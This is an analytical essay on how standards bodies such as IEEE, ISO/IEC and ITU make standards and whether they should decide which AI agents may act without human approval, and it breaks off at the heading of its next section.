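# Technical standards bodies and the question of which AI systems may act alone

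## How technical standards are made and what acting alone means

A technical standard is a published document that sets requirements, definitions or test methods for a product, system or process. Standards cover the pitch of screw threads, the radio signals of Wi-Fi routers and the way laboratories test fuses. Most are voluntary, meaning that no law requires anyone to follow them. Companies follow them anyway, usually because their products have to work with other companies' products or because a customer insists. Standards bodies develop and publish these documents, and each has an agreed procedure for drafting, comment and voting.

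Several standards bodies have begun projects on AI agents. An AI agent is a software system, built on one or more AI models, that takes actions in an environment, such as searching the web, running code or placing an order. Le Poidevin reported for Reuters in July 2026 that the International Telecommunication Union was concerned that agents may impersonate people and take decisions that nobody authorised. Calling a decision unauthorised assumes that somebody could have authorised it, but no single institution is currently responsible for deciding which agents may act without a person approving each step. Standards bodies are one candidate for this role. How well suited they are depends first on how they reach decisions and how their documents become binding.

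### Who writes standards

Each member country has one seat in ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and one in IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission), which it fills with a national body such as the British Standards Institution. The two organisations run a joint committee on information technology, which has a subcommittee for AI.

The International Telecommunication Union is a treaty organisation and "the UN agency for digital technologies" (ITU, 2026). Governments belong as member states, and companies and universities can join its technical work. The IEEE is a professional association of engineers. Its standards arm, the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), admits both individuals and companies and describes its mission as "voluntary consensus standardization" for industry, government and the public.

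The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the protocols that computers use to communicate over the internet, which are agreed formats and sequences of messages. It has no formal membership. Anyone can join a mailing list and argue, and the chairs judge whether there is "rough consensus". The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) does similar work for the web, but has organisations as paying members. There are also many industry consortia, such as the Bluetooth Special Interest Group, in which companies that want a shared specification set their own terms for admission and voting.

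The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the Department of Commerce. It researches measurement, sends staff to other bodies' committees and publishes voluntary guidance such as its AI Risk Management Framework. It also writes some binding standards, chiefly for the security of federal computer systems, but these apply to government agencies rather than the general public. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) lists NIST beside IEEE, ISO and IEC as a standards organisation, which is only partly right.

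Who votes on a standard depends on which standards body receives the proposal, and the voters may be countries, companies or individual engineers. None of these bodies lets the public vote, although some accept public comments.

### How the IEEE makes a standard

Engineers who want an IEEE standard on AI agents need a standing committee to supervise the work, typically one that belongs to an IEEE technical society. Under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual*, they have six months from their first meeting to file a project authorisation request, a form that sets out what the standard will cover. The supervising committee can extend this deadline once, by six months. The form goes to the New Standards Committee (NesCom), which makes a recommendation to the IEEE SA Standards Board, which decides at one of its quarterly meetings. An authorised project has four years to finish.

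The four years can be extended. In one batch of recommendations that IEEE SA published, NesCom backed all 29 requests for extensions, including those for a guide for verifying autonomous systems and a recommended practice on how organisations should govern AI. In the same batch, NesCom recommended two new projects with agents in their titles, one on technical requirements for "knowledge management agents" and one on the architecture of robot agents in factories. IEEE Computer Society's *Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee* lists a third project, P3394, among its current work, on the interface of agents built on large language models (the text-trained models behind chatbots). Judging by their titles, none of the three is about when an agent may act without a person's approval.

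A working group writes the draft. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws* provide two ways to form the group. Under the individual method, participants act on their own qualifications and experience and can join without paying a membership fee. Under the entity method, the members are companies, government agencies or universities, and their representatives may act on instructions from their employers. Under both methods, meetings are open to interested parties, and participants must disclose their employers and anyone else who pays for their participation. If one organisation or interest comes to dominate, IEEE SA's default remedy is to merge the votes of everyone affiliated with it into a single vote.

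A balloting group, rather than the working group, votes on whether to approve the draft. IEEE SA forms this group through an invitation that stays open for at least 15 days, and non-members can join by paying a per-ballot fee. Everyone in the group chooses an interest category, such as producer, user or general interest, and no category may make up more than one-third of the group. A group of individuals should have at least ten members, and a group of entities needs at least five. The one-third cap is the main safeguard against an industry writing its own rules, but it is somewhat weaker than it looks because individuals choose their category based on their technical background. An engineer at a firm that both builds and uses agents could plausibly register as either a producer or a user.

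The first ballot lasts at least 30 days, and two separate 75% thresholds apply to it. One concerns turnout:

return rate = (approve + do not approve + abstain) ÷ members of the balloting group

If this falls short of 75%, IEEE SA can hold the ballot open for up to 60 days more, after which the ballot fails. The other threshold concerns support:

approval rate = approve ÷ (approve + do not approve with comment)

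A negative vote without a comment counts towards the return rate but is left out of the approval rate. The process is also invalid if 30% or more of the returned ballots are abstentions.

Together, these thresholds mean that, in an extreme case, a standard can pass by "consensus" with the votes of fewer than half the group. In a balloting group of 40, 30 returned ballots are enough, and up to eight of those can be abstentions. If eight members abstain, 17 votes in favour out of the remaining 22 give an approval rate of 77%, and the draft passes with the support of 17 of the 40 members.

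Members who lose a vote are protected mainly by a right to a reply. For every comment, a comment resolution group, which is all or part of the working group, must record whether it accepted, revised or rejected the proposed change, and must give reasons unless it accepted the change as written. All substantive changes to the draft and any unresolved negative votes with comments then go back to the whole balloting group in a recirculation ballot of at least ten days. The group receives each objector's name, the exact text of the objection and the reply, and members can change their votes. Once the draft has reached 75% approval, new comments must be limited to parts that changed, are affected by those changes, or are still in dispute.

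Anyone outside the balloting group may buy the draft and comment on it during a public review, which opens with the first ballot and lasts 60 days. Commenters are owed a response but have no vote.

If objections still remain, the committee may spend a brief period trying to settle them. After that, IEEE SA wants the draft sent onward, citing "an obligation to the majority" to publish quickly. The file, including any unresolved objections, goes to a Review Committee (RevCom) and then to the Standards Board, where 75% of the voting members present must approve.

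The Board's approval certifies that the group followed the procedure and reached consensus, but the Board does not reassess the engineering. IEEE SA offers no appeal against technical decisions, and the Board will not consider a claim based solely on ethical considerations; it refers such claims to committees that deal with members' conduct. These rules are sensible for most standards, but they could matter for a standard on unsupervised agents. A person who believes that some decisions should never go to a machine would have to present that belief as a comment on the draft text, where it would compete with comments about message formats.

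Under the revision clause of IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual*, revising a standard follows the same procedure as creating a new one, and the entire text is open to objection. A standard that has not completed a revision within ten years becomes inactive, according to IEEE SA's *Maintenance of IEEE Standards FAQs*. For very new technologies there is also a trial-use standard, which collects comments and expires after three years at most. It needs the same authorisation and ballot as any other standard, so it is no faster to introduce. A new standard can take nearly seven years, as with IEEE SA's *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2024), whose project began in June 2017 and won Board approval in May 2024.

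### How ISO and IEC vote

In ISO and IEC, engineers write the standards, and countries vote on them through their national bodies. Each project belongs to a committee, which national bodies join as participating members (P-members) or observers. P-members nominate the experts in the working groups, who then act in a personal capacity.

The ISO/IEC Directives (2026), which both organisations follow, set out the stages of making a standard. A committee may first keep an idea as a preliminary item for up to 24 months. A formal proposal for a new standard goes to a ballot, which lasts 12 weeks by default. To pass, it needs the approval of two-thirds of the P-members voting, and at least four of them must promise to provide experts, or at least five if the committee has 17 or more P-members. Negative votes without a justification do not count.

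The working group then drafts until it has consensus, and the committee draft goes to the national bodies for eight to 16 weeks of comment. ISO and IEC expect the main argument over content at this stage. It normally ends without a vote. The committee's chair judges whether there is consensus, which the Directives define as general agreement with no "sustained opposition" to substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leadership decides whose opposition qualifies. It must hear those opponents and try in good faith to satisfy them, but they have no veto. If consensus is in doubt, a two-thirds vote of the P-members can settle it.

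At the enquiry stage, every national body can vote on the draft over 12 weeks. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from P-members are in favour and no more than one-quarter of all votes are negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments don't count. As ISO points out, the second condition includes votes from countries that had no part in developing the text. Suppose 24 P-members vote 18 to 6 in favour, which is 75%, and 16 other countries vote 10 to 6 in favour. The draft fails despite majority support in both groups, because 12 of the 40 votes, or 30%, are negative.

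A draft that passes and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication. If the committee changes it, a final draft can go out for another six-week vote under the same two conditions. The technical content is frozen by then. The default ballots and comment periods for the full route total 38 weeks (12 for the proposal, eight for the committee draft, 12 for the enquiry and six for the final vote), not counting the time spent drafting and answering comments.

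ISO and IEC also publish documents that need less agreement:

| Document | Vote needed | May contain requirements? | Life |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Two-thirds of P-members' votes in favour, and at most one-quarter of all votes negative | Yes | First review within five years; renewable |
| Technical Specification | Two-thirds of P-members voting | Yes | First review within five years; renewable |
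| Publicly Available Specification | Simple majority of P-members voting | Yes | Six years at most, then conversion or withdrawal |
| Technical Report | Simple majority of P-members voting | No, information only | First review within five years; renewable |

A committee can choose a Technical Specification when a subject is "still under development", and a Publicly Available Specification when the market need is urgent. AI agents seem to meet both criteria. The drawback of this lighter procedure is that ISO/IEC expressly allow competing specifications on the same subject. Two committees, or two factions of one, could publish different conditions for an agent to run unattended, and both documents would comply with the rules.

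National bodies may republish any of these documents as their own standards. This is one way a document published in Geneva gets a local number and, sometimes, a place in local regulation.

### What an ITU focus group can issue

ITU's telecommunication standards, called Recommendations, are not binding until a country writes them into its own law. Standing study groups prepare them and can also set up focus groups, which are quicker to form and have looser working methods. A focus group can start work between study group meetings once a review committee agrees.

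In July 2026 ITU launched a Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI. A focus group gathers experts before any formal standard exists, as The Next Web's *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (2026) noted, though press coverage made the launch sound like the arrival of rules. ITU's terms of reference for the group include identifying criteria and benchmarks for assessing systems of trust and digital identity, with human oversight as one of the characteristics to assess. The group can pass its output to its parent study group, but only the study group can turn it into a Recommendation, through its normal approval procedure. ITU (2024) concedes that study groups have commonly had to rework such output because many focus group participants had never written a technical specification.

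ITU's study groups are doing the work that could lead to a standard. Study Group 17, which handles security, told the IETF in *Update of SG17 on agentic AI* (ITU, 2026) that it had 25 work items on agentic AI, 17 of them new that summer. One foundational text had reached "determination", the point at which ITU consults its member states before approving a Recommendation. The study group also asked the IETF for a table matching the IETF's work against its own, which suggests that neither side yet knew the full extent of the overlap. In July, ITU (2026) registered a separate draft Recommendation that would only define terms for AI agents in networks, because existing work lacks a shared vocabulary.

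### Checking that something meets a standard

Conformity assessment is the process of checking whether a product meets a standard. In the simplest form, the maker checks its own product and signs a declaration. This is cheap, and it is the normal arrangement for low-risk goods. The buyer can also inspect or test the product before purchasing it. In certification, an outside body checks the product and confirms the result in writing.

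A certifier takes a fee from the company it examines, so people also need a reason to trust the certifier. Accreditation is the usual way to provide one. Many countries have a single government-recognized accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which examines the certifier's competence and impartiality but not the product. An accredited certificate for an AI agent would therefore rest on both the certifier's judgment that the agent meets the standard and the accreditation body's judgment that the certifier is competent to assess it.

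Both judgments depend on a test. Agarwal and Nene divide the testing process into five layers, using fairness as the example. A law requires AI systems to be fair; a standard defines what fairness requires; a standardised procedure sets out how to assess it; tools and metrics are used to carry out the assessment; and a certifier confirms the outcome. Standards organisations are responsible for the second and third layers. Researchers and industry supply the tools, and developers and auditors provide the certificates. If a layer is missing, the ones below it have little basis. Agarwal and Nene found such gaps when they applied the scheme to AI fairness and AI incident reporting, including a lack of standardised assessment procedures and reporting mechanisms.

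The AI standards they cite cover different things, so a certificate means something different for each. IEEE 3129-2023 sets out test procedures for the robustness of image recognition services, so a result under it concerns how a service behaves. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard. An organisation certified under it has shown that it has policies, responsibilities and reviews in place for its AI work, but not that a particular agent is safe to leave alone.

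Ambiguous clauses are a smaller difficulty. IEEE SA does not offer interpretations of its standards, so in practice certifiers decide what an ambiguous clause means, and they may reach different answers until somebody revises the text.

### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

A standards body cannot compel anyone to follow its standards. It could publish one requiring an agent to stop and get a person's approval before spending more than a set sum, but any compulsion to comply would come from others who adopt the standard.

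A contract is the most direct way to make a standard binding. A bank that buys an agent can write the standard into the purchase agreement, and a supplier whose agent exceeds the spending limit is then in breach. The standard binds that supplier only in its dealings with that bank, and only while the contract runs. Large buyers can change a whole market this way because suppliers seldom want to maintain two versions of a product.

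Governments are among the largest buyers. In the United States, the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies in their work, including purchasing, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. If agencies required bidders to meet the imagined spending rule, it would bind every company that wanted federal business but not those that sold only to private customers.

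Insurers can refuse to cover losses from an AI agent that lacks a certificate, or charge more to cover them. The usual precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in Chicago in 1894 with money from insurers who were paying for fires in badly wired buildings. It worked because the insurers could learn from past claims. The record of claims for AI agents is short, so insurers have little basis for deciding which standards justify a lower premium.

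When something has gone wrong and a negligence case follows, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a recognised standard is evidence of what that care required. A company whose agent emptied a customer's account would have trouble justifying its decision to switch off an approval step that the standard required. Compliance helps a defendant but does not rule out liability. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, even though most tug owners at the time did not supply them. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an entire trade may lag behind what prudence requires, and the same reasoning would apply to a standard that an industry had set too low.

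A standard has the most force when a law refers to it. A statute or regulation can require compliance with a named standard, as many US states do with the National Electrical Code, which a private association writes. If the law cites a particular edition, the legislature has at least had the chance to read what it is enacting. If it cites whatever edition is current, the standards body can change the law by changing its document, so some legal systems restrict this. A law can also offer an advantage for following a standard without requiring it. In the European Union, those who follow harmonised standards are presumed to meet the matching legal duty. International trade law adds some pressure to use standards, because members of the World Trade Organization have agreed to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist, unless the standards would be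 ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose.

In each of these cases, the standards body writes the text, but a person or institution outside it makes the decision that gives the text its force, and can be asked to justify that decision. How much the text leaves for others to decide is a separate question, and for AI agents the answer depends on what the text covers.

### Autonomy, capability and permission

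Discussions of AI agents tend to confuse capability, autonomy and permission to act alone. Capability is what a system can do, and autonomy is how far its makers designed it to work without supervision. Permission to act alone is a decision that a given system may take given actions in a given setting without a person approving each one.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, give the clearest case for separating the first two. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement", and give the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It may run all day in the background of an application, doing large numbers of calculations with nobody watching, so its autonomy is high although it can do very little. An agent with many tools that stops to ask its user for feedback before going on can do far more,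 but it is less autonomous.

(In this example Feng and colleagues are strictly contrasting autonomy with what they call agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which the choice of tools restricts. They use "capability" more narrowly, for how well an agent performs on benchmarks, and they make the same point about it: an agent that scores well can still have low autonomy if it must consult the user before every action. Both are matters of what a system can do, and the distinction between them makes no difference to the argument here.)

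Feng and colleagues also vary an agent's autonomy while keeping its model, tools and computer the same. The user's request stays the same too, asking for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. In the most restrained version, the user plans the work and the agent suggests search queries or summarises a report when asked. In a freer version, the agent plans and carries out the work, and the user comments on the results and can pause the agent. They distinguish five levels of autonomy, from one where the user operates the agent to one where the user only observes it.

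As an argument about design, this seems right. A developer can set an agent's autonomy independently of its capability, but capability still matters to how much autonomy the agent should have. The calculator agent can safely run unsupervised largely because there is so little it could do wrong. If it is given access to a payment system, the decision to let it run unsupervised needs another look, even if nobody has changed the setting that governs when it asks for help.

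Capability and autonomy are facts about a system, and in principle an engineer can establish them by testing it or reading its design. Permission comes from a person or institution, which can withhold it even from a system that is able to do the job. A hospital might let an agent book appointments unattended but forbid the same agent, with the same settings, to change a prescription. The calculator agent's developer may have built it to run all day, but the accounts department may still insist that a clerk look at the totals before anyone pays an invoice. Conversely, a company may be content for its agent to act alone but find that the developer built it to ask for approval first.

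Capability, autonomy and permission call for different sorts of document from a standards body. A test method can cover capability, and design requirements can cover autonomy, for example by specifying when an agent must pause. Either could go through IEEE or ISO procedures fairly easily, since engineers routinely vote on such documents. Permission, however, requires someone with authority over the setting where the agent will work, and a judgment about how much risk the people there should bear.

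The definition of autonomy also leaves that authority to decide whether approval must come from a person. Feng and colleagues define a "user" as any entity, human or AI, that asks for an agent's services. By their definition, an agent that submits each step to a second agent for approval has low autonomy, even if no person sees any of the steps.

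## The case for letting engineering consensus bodies write the rules

A supporter of standards bodies could want them to write the rules on which agents may act alone, in addition to test methods and design requirements. In *Standards for AI Governance*, Cihon (2019) argues in detail that these bodies are a good place to make international rules for AI. He was writing about AI research and development in general, years before companies sold agents that could place orders or run code unattended. His argument still extends fairly well to permission to act alone, because most of his premises concern the institutions rather than a particular kind of AI.

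### Expertise, reach and revision

Some AI policies need coordination between countries, and Cihon thinks that people outside government achieve more by working through established organisations than by trying to found new ones. ISO, IEC and the IEEE already have procedures, members and a long record of getting their standards adopted.

Standards bodies also have the experts. An engineer in a working group drafts the actual clause and keeps her job. A legislature, by contrast, hears a few specialists and then writes the law itself, a UN expert group can only advise, and a researcher who joins a regulatory agency may have to give up research. Anyone who wants to change a draft standard generally has to give technical reasons, and Cihon thinks people accept standards as legitimate because they reflect expert opinion. This expertise matters a good deal for rules about agents. If an agent loses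 its connection halfway through a payment, it could retry, stop or call a person, and a software engineer is better placed than a member of parliament to know what each choice would do.

The acceptable error rate for an agent working unsupervised is less clearly an engineering question. Cihon concedes in a footnote that technical reasoning can support several versions of the same standard, each of which distributes costs and benefits differently. Two engineers could agree that an agent misdirects one payment in 50,000 and still disagree about whether it needs supervision, and knowing more about payment systems would not settle the matter. The experts who take part are also an uneven sample, since small companies and civil society groups often lack the money and time to attend, as ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) acknowledges.

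Multinational companies can spread standards across borders without a treaty. If a standard becomes law in a large market, a company that sells there may find it cheaper to comply everywhere. It then has a reason to lobby other governments for the same rule, so that local competitors bear the same cost. Cihon gives the example of DuPont, which lobbied for a worldwide ban on ozone-depleting chemicals after the United States had regulated them. Standards can also spread with less help from the law. ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, had nearly 40,000 certifications in 159 countries in 2017.

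Business groups like this argument. In *AI governance and standards* (2025), the International Chamber of Commerce warns that national AI rules are diverging and urges governments to refer to international standards instead of writing technical requirements that could add unnecessary costs. The chamber has a financial interest here because it represents companies that would pay those costs. Still, a company that sells one agent in 30 countries has a real problem if each country defines supervision differently.

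Cihon also calls trade agreements "key levers", partly because, under the World Trade Organization agreement that favours international standards, a new standard can expose an old national regulation to challenge. However, the limits he lists make this argument much weaker for agents. The agreement covers products and their related processes, and scholars disagree about whether it applies to intangible digital goods, which include most agents. Governments may depart from a standard to address urgent safety or national security problems. Few disputes have ended successfully, and he cites 2015 figures of some 25,000 notices of national measures but only six disputes. A government that wanted stricter rules for unattended agents than ISO's would probably have little to fear from a trade complaint.

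Cihon found that governments mandate ISO standards in regulation, but he found none that mandate IEEE standards. The IEEE declared in 2017 that it followed the WTO's principles for international standards, but nobody had tested that claim when he wrote. He therefore recommended SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, as the better venue for long-term work, even though the IEEE was further along with its AI standards.

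Standards bodies can also revise a requirement without going back to a parliament. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) reports that IEEE's working group on transparency chose to ignore distant possibilities such as artificial general intelligence because it expected the IEEE to update the standard when the need arose. IEEE SA can also add a part to an existing standard, and it authorised an extension to its fail-safe standard about four months after publishing the original. But a full revision goes through the same ballot as a new standard, so the advantage is smaller than it sounds for a technology that changes every few months.

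Cihon's distinction between network standards and enforced standards is the most useful part of his paper for thinking about agents. Companies follow a network standard because others follow it, just as a phone is worth more when it can call many other phones. An enforced standard restrains companies from harming others, and each company gains by ignoring it unless an outsider checks compliance.

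Most ISO, IEC and IEEE standards are network standards for products, and a message format for agents is also a network standard. A rule that an agent must wait for approval is an enforced standard, because a company that skips the approval saves on wages while customers or strangers bear part of the harm from a mistake. On this reasoning, engineers will write message formats without much prompting, but approval rules will need pressure from governments, buyers or the public.

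Enforced standards do sometimes spread. ISO 14001, on environmental management, had over 360,000 certifications in 2017, although certification can cost more than $100,000 per facility. Cihon treats this adoption as a reason for hope, but only moderate hope, because the standard plainly has not solved the larger environmental problems. The test for AI agents is whether standards bodies have begun to write enforced standards for them.

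### Two finished IEEE standards and a certificate

IEEE 7009-2024 covers fail-safe design, which means designing a system to end up in a safe condition when something goes wrong. A railway brake that clamps when it loses air pressure is the classic example. *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2021) traces the failures the standard must address to the stresses of the operating environment, worn components and the system's inadequate model of its surroundings. The last of these applies directly to AI agents. A purchasing agent might assume that a supplier's year-old price list is current, and a fail-safe design would have it stop when the invoice is twice the expected amount.

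IEEE SA describes the standard as a baseline of methods and tools for developing, implementing and using such mechanisms. Ken Wallace, who chairs the working group, calls it a "requirement-based framework". A developer who follows it therefore has to design in a safe response to failure that users and regulators can examine.

The way the group worked supports Cihon's point about expertise. To help members review drafts, Wallace's group compiled a list of published research, which had reached 322 sources by June 2023, five months before the ballot began. The public version has 505 (some of them collected for the extension), and nearly three-quarters are systematic syntheses of earlier work. Wallace warns that a source on the list did not necessarily influence the standard. Even so, a parliamentary committee seems unlikely to read this much research on fail-safe design.

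The project's original authorisation request, which Cihon quotes, promised "clear procedures for measuring, testing, and certifying a system's ability to fail safely". Such a certificate would be useful, but it would cover what the system does after a failure, not whether it should have been running alone. A hospital might well want fail-safe mechanisms even in an agent that a pharmacist supervises all day.

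The extension, IEEE's *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, comes somewhat closer. It is still in development and will define capabilities for intervening when a system behaves anomalously. These are meant to form part of an operational safety management system, the procedures an organisation uses to control risk in its daily work. The standard could specify how to intervene, but the organisation would presumably still choose which tasks to hand over to the system.

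IEEE 7001-2021 covers transparency, and its drafters had to turn a vague virtue into something an assessor could check. They named five groups who need information about an autonomous system: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 to 5. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes the levels in the published version as running from minimally acceptable to stringent. Winfield and colleagues give shortened versions of two of the scales from the draft, as they apply to robots:

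| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual that explains how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation of the same material | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's physical actions |
| 3 | A function that explains the robot's last action on request | A log in an existing standard format that also records high-level decisions |
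| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if ...?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

At each level, the assessor checks only whether the robot demonstrably has the required property. This is good standards work because two assessors who look at the same robot should usually agree.

The draft leaves others to decide how much transparency is enough. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a robot would pass just by having a suitable manual. Winfield and colleagues say that a bare claim of compliance would therefore be misleading, and that the right level depends on the harm a failure could cause.

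A fictional company designing a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals illustrates how a designer would choose levels from the standard's scale. For accident investigators, the company chooses level 3. It sees no need for level 4, which would record the robot's reasons, because the robot has only a few behaviours and does not learn. For lawyers, it chooses level 4, which in their case includes complete audit trails. It chooses these levels after visiting healthcare facilities and plans to check the design with an ethical risk assessment.

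The same would hold for a software agent. A bank could build an agent that records its reasons for every transfer and still require a clerk to approve each one. A high score might even do harm if managers misread it. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people over-confident in a model, and an over-confident manager is more likely to stop requiring the clerk's approval too soon.

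The IEEE also runs CertifAIEd, a certification programme for organisations and individual professionals with criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. It grew out of a programme that Cihon described in 2019, which then covered only bias, transparency and accountability; it was unclear how far outsiders would verify the results. An agent could treat customers fairly and protect their data, yet still be a poor choice to handle their money unsupervised. Accountability is the criterion most relevant to whether an agent may act alone, because a person who must answer for its actions has a reason to limit them.

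### The IEEE's agent projects

IEEE 7001 and 7009 apply to autonomous systems of all kinds, from robot toys to vehicles. The IEEE has since authorised several projects specifically on agents.

P3777, IEEE's *Standard for Benchmarking and Performance Metrics of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents*, dates from December 2025. It will define metrics, evaluation protocols and reporting requirements so that people can compare agents on the same terms. IEEE prefers "objective, binary evaluation measures", where an agent either passes or fails, and suggests that the benchmarks might cover efficiency, robustness, adaptability and ethical compliance. A bank could then decide which agents may run unattended by setting a pass mark on an IEEE benchmark.

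IEEE's P3931, *Standard for Agent Description, Discovery, and Registry (ADDR) Interoperability*, authorised in March 2026, states most clearly what an agent standard will leave out. It expressly excludes identity frameworks, trust scoring systems and "collaborative governance policies". It will define a machine-readable description of what an agent can do, registries that hold these descriptions, and ways for one system to search them for a suitable agent. It will also cover methods for detecting misleading or malicious descriptions.

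P3931 provides for revoking an agent's registration, but revocation would affect the agent's entry in a registry, not its permission to act. An unregistered agent could go on working for anyone willing to run it. Excluding governance is probably wise, because companies with different policies on supervision can share a registry more easily if joining does not commit them to one policy.

P3945, IEEE's *Standard for a System Architecture of Industrial Intelligent Agents*, will define roles for agents in factories and patterns for how they interact and exchange data. Sub-project P3945.1 covers messages between agents from different vendors, and P3945.2 covers the interfaces agents use to reach tools, data and control systems. An interface between an agent and a valve is an obvious place to put an approval step. Because IEEE wants these interactions to be auditable, a manager could also check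 later what the agent did. The scope does not address which valves an agent may open by itself.

P3709 is harder to judge. IEEE's *Standard for Framework and Technical Requirements of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, authorised in September 2025, has a scope of two sentences. The scope calls for a technical framework that addresses commercial use and "defines specific technical requirements". Under that wording, the working group could require agents to pause for approval before certain actions, but it could equally fill the standard with required components and interfaces. P3709 is the most likely of these four projects to produce a rule on acting alone, though its scope does not commit the group to writing one.

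So far, the projects fit the pattern expected from Cihon's distinction. Engineers are describing, measuring and connecting agents, and companies have commercial reasons to want all three.

### SC 42, NIST and the ITU

ISO and IEC have gone further on human control. In early 2019, SC 42's group on trustworthiness was working only on three technical reports, which cannot contain requirements. In 2024, SC 42 published a Technical Specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200, on the controllability of automated AI systems. SC 42 defines a system as controllable if a person or another external agent can intervene in its functioning. TS 8200 covers how a controller can observe the system's state, how control passes from one party to another, what resources the transfer takes, and how to verify that it works. SC 42 has also worked on guidance for human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105.

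This work bears on permission more directly than a message format does, because an organisation would be rash to let an agent run alone if nobody could take control back from it. Controllability is a condition for granting permission, but an agent can meet it without having been given permission. The controller may also be another machine, as may the user in Feng and colleagues' definition.

ISO (2026) lists a proposal with a more promising title, "Governance Framework for Managing Agent Trustworthiness", among its new work items for August, but it belongs to a different committee, the one on blockchain and distributed ledgers. The ballot on whether to start the project is due to close on 30 October 2026. The ITU has also informed SC 42, in *LS/o on new work item of TR.ltf-AAI* (2025), of its own study of the "landscape" of trust frameworks for agentic AI, which sounds like a survey of the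 field.

NIST supports standards mainly to promote the adoption of AI agents. When it launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, it warned in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* that doubts about agents' reliability, and agents that could not work together, might leave innovators with "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption". NIST wants industry to lead the writing of standards, with its help, and the United States to lead in the international bodies. It also plans to support open protocols and fund research on agents' security and identity.

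NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) presents the case for consensus bodies in its most commercial form. It notes that agents can already work autonomously for hours, and NIST wants them to do so securely and more widely. The announcement does not address whether some agents should not work this way. It describes the guidelines NIST will produce as voluntary and as an input to industry's own standards. The part of the programme that comes closest to deciding what agents may do is a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation, since authorisation concerns what a given agent may access. NIST invited comments on the paper until April.

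The ITU has asked the question more directly than anyone else. On the founding page of its Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI (FG-TIDA), it argues that the "core question" is not only what an agent is but also "whether, and under what conditions, that entity should be trusted to act". According to IT-Online's *New ITU initiative to build trust in AI behaviour and identity* (2026), the group will develop frameworks to preserve "meaningful human control" over tasks such as making financial transactions and operating critical infrastructure. Such a framework could come close to a rule on permission, for example by allowing an agent with a particular credential and a recent assessment to make payments up to a set amount.

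The planned outputs are more modest: common terminology, reference architectures, models for assurance over an agent's lifecycle, mechanisms for exchanging credentials, benchmarks for continuous assessment, and a roadmap for further standards. The benchmarks and trust frameworks could help somebody decide which agents to trust with a task, but none of the outputs would specify which agents those are, and a focus group cannot issue a Recommendation anyway.

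The group has not met yet. The ITU plans a first meeting in Paris in November 2026 and a second in Geneva in January. It has invited specialists in policy, law and regulation as well as engineers. That seems sensible, but it suggests the ITU does not see trust in agents as a purely technical question, which weakens the argument that engineers should settle it because they have the expertise.

### Whether definitions and tests must come first

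Supporters of standards bodies can reasonably reply that none of the scopes grants permission because the work is at an early stage, and nobody can sensibly decide which agents may act alone before there are agreed terms and reliable tests. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs the focus group's parent study group, told IT-Online that the ITU was deliberately taking time "to get the foundations right". In a short restatement of his paper, Cihon likewise calls standards "a first step".

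This is convincing as a claim about order. Suppose a hospital decides that only agents with low autonomy may handle patient records. The rule is of little use if one supplier counts approval by a second AI system as close supervision and another counts only approval by a person. A shared definition would let the hospital say which it meant, and a shared test would let it check the supplier's answer. Without them, each buyer has to work out its own.

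Cihon supports the point with history, arguing that agreement on definitions and measurement has often prepared the way for enforceable agreements. His examples are nuclear test bans and the protection of the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set up a framework for cooperation on the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol followed two years later with binding limits on the chemicals that damaged it.

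The ozone case, however, is evidence against giving standards bodies the final decision. Scientists measured the damage, but governments negotiated both agreements and chose which chemicals to restrict and how quickly. If AI agents were regulated the same way, engineers would supply the terms and the tests, and a public authority would decide which agents could act alone. Standards bodies would have a substantial role, but a smaller one than writing the rules. The authority's decision would not follow automatically from the engineers' work, either. Cihon says that standards need "institutional entrepreneurs" to put them to use, and most of the enforcement he describes comes from governments, large buyers and trade rules.

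If the group behind P3777 standardises a measure of how efficiently agents finish their tasks, and nobody standardises a measure of how often they exceed their instructions, later regulators will have comparable figures only for efficiency. This gives people who care about supervision a reason to join the working groups now, while the metrics are still undecided, even if they think someone else should make the final decision.

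Companies already let agents work unattended for hours, and each company decides for itself what its agents may do. Waiting for definitions before writing rules lets this unsupervised work continue.

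## The case for law deciding and standards supplying the method

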